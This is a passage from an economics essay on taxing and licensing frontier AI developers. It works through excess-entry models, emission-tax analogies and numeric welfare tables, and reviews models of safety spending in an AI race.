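The levy can also be negative. Suppose many customers depend on one model, so that a single fault affects all of them at once, and the harm from a developer equals the square of its output. A developer that sells 20 units does 400 of harm, while two that sell 10 each do 200 in total. The last unit sold by the larger developer adds about 40 of harm, but a tax of 40 on all 20 units would collect 800, twice the harm it does. The government should give back 400. Carlton and Loury show that it can do this by exempting part of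 each firm's output from the tax, in this case half. Society then gets more and smaller developers than under the tax alone.

Spulber (1985), in *Effluent Regulation and Long-Run Optimality*, replied that one tax is enough if it falls on emissions rather than output. A tax on steel, for example, misses the smoke from starting the furnace. If the government taxes emissions at the harm from one more unit, each firm pays for its start-up smoke too, and the right number of firms enters without a separate levy. This holds if firms are small and only total emissions matter. Spulber calls a harm that depends separately on the number of firms "meaningless in general", because the pollution does the damage.

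For AI, the equivalent of smoke is risk. If a regulator could measure the expected harm each developer causes through theft, training and use, it could charge for that amount and would need no other tax. But nobody can measure that harm. Tokens and FLOPs are closer to tons of steel than to smoke, so Carlton and Loury's case for two charges is the more useful guide for now.

Spulber also points out that a tax on output gives a firm no reason to clean its smoke, because it pays the same either way. Similarly, a developer that pays a flat levy or a token tax doesn't lower its tax bill by guarding its models better. A discount for safeguards that an outside evaluator has checked would give developers some reason to do so.

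Spulber shows that if every firm must meet the same emission limit but pays nothing for the pollution it still emits, too many firms enter and total pollution is too high. A safety standard for AI with no charge attached could have the same flaw. Developers that met the standard would pay nothing for the remaining risk, and each new entrant would add to the total.

Collinge and Oates (1982) point out that even a tax on emissions can overcharge a large firm. If each extra ton of pollution does more damage than the one before, the firm's tax bill exceeds the harm it does. Suppose total harm is half the square of total emissions. Existing firms emit 10 tons and a newcomer would emit 10 more, raising the harm from 50 to 200. The last ton does about 20 of damage, so a tax of 20 per ton would charge the newcomer 200 for adding 150 of harm. The tax might therefore keep out a firm whose products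 were worth more than the harm it caused.

### Too many developers even without any harm

A fifth developer can be a poor use of resources even if AI is perfectly safe. The fifth developer in the example market gains 50 by entering, but it adds only 4 units to total sales because it takes the rest of its sales from rivals. Customers value those 4 units at about 62 each, and each costs 40 to supply, so the gain to society before training costs is 88. Training the fifth model costs 350, which leaves society worse off by 262.

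The table shows the net benefit to society for each number of developers, meaning the value of the service to customers minus the cost of training and supplying it. Levies don't count as a cost because the government receives the money. The last two columns subtract a harm of 300 per developer and a harm of 60 per unit of use.

| Developers | Total use | No harm | Harm of 300 per developer | Harm of 60 per unit |
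|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 5,050 | 4,750 | 1,450 |
| 2 | 80 | 5,700 | 5,100 | 900 |
| 3 | 90 | 5,700 | 4,800 | 300 |
| 4 | 96 | 5,512 | 4,312 | −248 |
| 5 | 100 | 5,250 | 3,750 | −750 |

Without any harm, two or three developers would be best, though five enter. Mankiw and Whinston show that the gap can be much larger. In markets like the example, the best number of firms N* satisfies

(N* + 1)³ = (a − c)²/(bF)

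while free entry produces a number whose square, after adding one, equals the same quantity. If three firms would be best, seven enter, and if eight would be best, twenty-six do. They suggest a licence fee as a remedy. Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014), in *Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, extend the finding to some industries where larger firms produce more cheaply.

In such markets, the number of surplus firms grows as the fixed cost falls, but each wastes less. The total loss to society approaches zero along with the fixed cost if competition then drives the price down to marginal cost. Frontier AI has very high fixed costs, so even one surplus developer could waste a lot of money.

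But this tendency towards excess entry depends on firms selling the same product. A developer with a different kind of model may give customers more value than they pay for, and it ignores that extra value when it decides whether to enter. Mankiw and Whinston show that the extra value can outweigh the sales the developer takes from rivals, so that too few firms enter.

The alternative markets used earlier differ in whether too many or too few developers enter. On Salop's circle, where every buyer buys one unit, five developers enter, but three would serve the buyers at the lowest total cost, including the cost of a poor match. In the market where customers have a fixed budget and prefer to spread it over several models, five enter, but eight or nine would be best. Even ignoring risk, a levy that removed a developer would help in the first market and do harm in the second.

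If each developer causes harm of 300, two developers are best in the example market. A levy of 300 leaves three, because it corrects the harm but not the tendency towards excess entry. The levy would have to be above 550 to leave two. A per-unit tax of just over 45 would also leave two, but it would cut use from 80 units to 50, although use does no harm in this case. The net benefit would then be about 3,440, compared with 5,100 with the higher levy.

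### A licence fee with a lower tax

Katsoulacos and Xepapadeas (1994) found in *Environmental Policy Under Oligopoly with Endogenous Market Structure* that when firms can enter a market freely, the best emission tax can be higher than the harm if it is the only instrument the government has. Economists used to expect the best tax on a polluting firm with market power to be lower than the harm, since such a firm already sells too little. Gautier and Fikru explain that the higher tax also holds back excess entry.

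Lee (1999) finds that the best per-unit tax can be below, equal to or above the harm per unit, depending on the curvature of the demand curve. If demand is a straight line, as in the example market, the two considerations cancel out, and the best tax exactly equals the harm per unit, provided the number of developers can be a fraction.

With a single tax, a regulator has to compromise between limiting use and limiting entry. Katsoulacos and Xepapadeas find that a licence fee combined with an emission tax set below the harm from emissions can work better than a single tax.

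In the example market, suppose each unit of use does harm of 60 (the last column of the table). A tax of 60 per unit leaves two developers selling 20 units each, for a net benefit of 900. That is no better than with two untaxed developers, because the tax cuts use too far, to 40 units. The best total is 60 units, where the price equals the supply cost of 40 plus the harm of 60.

A tax of 30 would make two developers sell exactly that amount, but a third developer would then enter. Adding a licence fee of 200 keeps the third developer out, because three developers would each earn about 506 before fixed costs, which is less than the 550 each would owe for training (350) and the fee (200). The tax of 30 and the fee together give a net benefit of 1,100, compared with about 1,049 for the best per-unit tax alone.

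By this measure, a monopoly would be better still. One untaxed developer would choose to sell 60 units, and society would pay for only one training run, for a net benefit of 1,450. The government could get this result with a licence fee of 1,300 and no tax on use, even though all the harm comes from use. Few regulators would want to do this. The calculation leaves out variety, the risk that a company without rivals stops improving, and who receives the profits.

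### When the tax itself keeps a rival out

A government that can use only an emission tax may set it high just to stop a second firm from entering. Schoonbeek and de Vries use their model of a monopolist and a possible rival, described earlier, to work out when this would be good policy.

In their example, the price is 10 minus twice total output. Production costs nothing, each unit of output causes 3 units of emissions, and the rival must pay 2 to enter. With a tax of τ per unit of emissions, two firms would each earn

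(10 − 3τ)²/18

before the entry cost. That falls to 2 when τ is 1.33, so a tax at that rate keeps the rival out. If the government prefers to have two firms, it sets a much lower tax, between 0.28 and 0.43 for the levels of harm in the table.

| Harm per unit of emissions | Welfare with two firms | Welfare with one | Incumbent's profit with a rival | Incumbent's profit alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
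| 1.30 | 7.30 | 6.90 | 4.65 | 4.50 |
| 1.35 | 6.85 | 6.67 | 4.43 | 4.50 |
| 1.40 | 6.41 | 6.45 | 4.21 | 4.50 |

At a harm of 1.30, the government and the incumbent both prefer a low tax with two firms to a high tax with a monopoly. At 1.35, the incumbent prefers the high tax but the government doesn't. At 1.40, both prefer the high tax. So an incumbent's support for a higher tax doesn't prove that the tax is bad policy, nor is it evidence that the incumbent is acting in the public interest.

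The government's choice is also very sensitive to its estimate of the harm. The best tax jumps from about 0.42 to 1.33 when the harm passes 1.39. Estimates of AI risk differ by far more than the 8% between the top and bottom rows of the table, so an incumbent could gain a lot by persuading the government to adopt a slightly higher estimate.

A licence fee would keep the rival out and hurt customers less than the high tax. Suppose the harm is 1.40 and the government replaces the emission tax with a fee of 3.6 for any newcomer, slightly more than a newcomer could earn. The monopolist then sells 2.5 units instead of 1.5, and welfare is 8.25 instead of 6.45. The incumbent would like this even more than the high tax, since its profit would rise from 4.50 to 12.50. If it had to pay the same fee, it would still keep 8.90.

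### Would fewer developers be safer?

In all these calculations, the harm from each developer stays the same when its rivals leave, but two theoretical models of AI safety suggest that it might change.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies a race in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, and a disaster hurts everyone. The paper examines how safety changes when computing becomes more expensive, as it would under a compute tax.

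The answer depends on how much harder a more capable model is to make safe. In their model, the odds that a developer avoids a disaster are proportional to

S^α/p^θ

where S is the computing spent on safety and p is the model's performance. Performance itself grows with the computing spent on it, raised to the power β. For identical developers, a higher price improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β.

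Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the dividing line is at θ = 1. If θ is 1.5, a developer that doubles its spending on both safety and performance cuts its odds of avoiding a disaster by 16%. More computing makes the race more dangerous in this case, so a compute tax reduces the risk. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling improves the odds by 19%, so a compute tax makes a disaster more likely. Nobody knows which case better describes frontier models. A fixed levy avoids this uncertainty as long as no developer leaves, because it doesn't change the price of computing.

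Jensen and colleagues also find that one developer with a large enough lead can be very safe. If a government makes computing cheap enough for a single developer, that developer's rivals can barely compete, and the developer can afford to spend heavily on safety. But a small advantage can reduce safety by making the race closer. The number of developers in the model is fixed, so the model doesn't directly show what would happen if a levy forced some of them to close. The findings come from solving the model numerically for many sets of values, not from a general proof.

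*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that competition can increase spending on safety. In Tsoy's model, one provider sells access to an AI system to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. When the chatbot gives bad advice, the agency loses customers or pays fines. Each agency spends more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, partly because a safer chatbot helps it win sales from the others.

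Adding an agency can reduce overall safety when there are few of them, because competition lowers profits and gives each agency less reason to invest. Once there are many, another agency raises overall safety, because the provider has more customers to pay for its own safety work.

A strict safety rule can affect entry in the same way as a levy. Tsoy finds that minimum standards never reduce safety investment as long as everyone stays in business, but a very strict standard could make the provider leave the market. The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes, and its competing companies use AI rather than develop it.

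Having fewer developers might reduce risk, mainly because each one is another place where a dangerous model could be stolen or escape, and because rivals in a close race may neglect safety. This is disputed, mainly because a developer with few rivals has less to lose by being careless, while more people depend on its model.

If five developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance is 4.9%. With two equally careful developers, it is 2%. But if having fewer rivals makes each of the two 2.5 times as likely to cause a catastrophe, the combined chance is again 4.9%, and customers have three fewer suppliers with no reduction in risk.

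If a regulator expects the remaining developers to stay about as careful or become more so, it has reason to use a fixed levy or a charge per training run. If it expects them to become much less careful, it should tax model use instead and exempt newcomers, or even subsidize them. Even then, an additional developer may not justify its training cost. In the example market, the fifth developer would have to reduce expected harm by more than 262 to do so, unless customers valued having another kind of model.

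Whichever view is right, a charge on use is needed to address misuse. The dispute is about whether to add a fixed charge. New York's assessment, the only charge on frontier developers already in law, doesn't settle this because the state hasn't said whether developers will pay equal shares.
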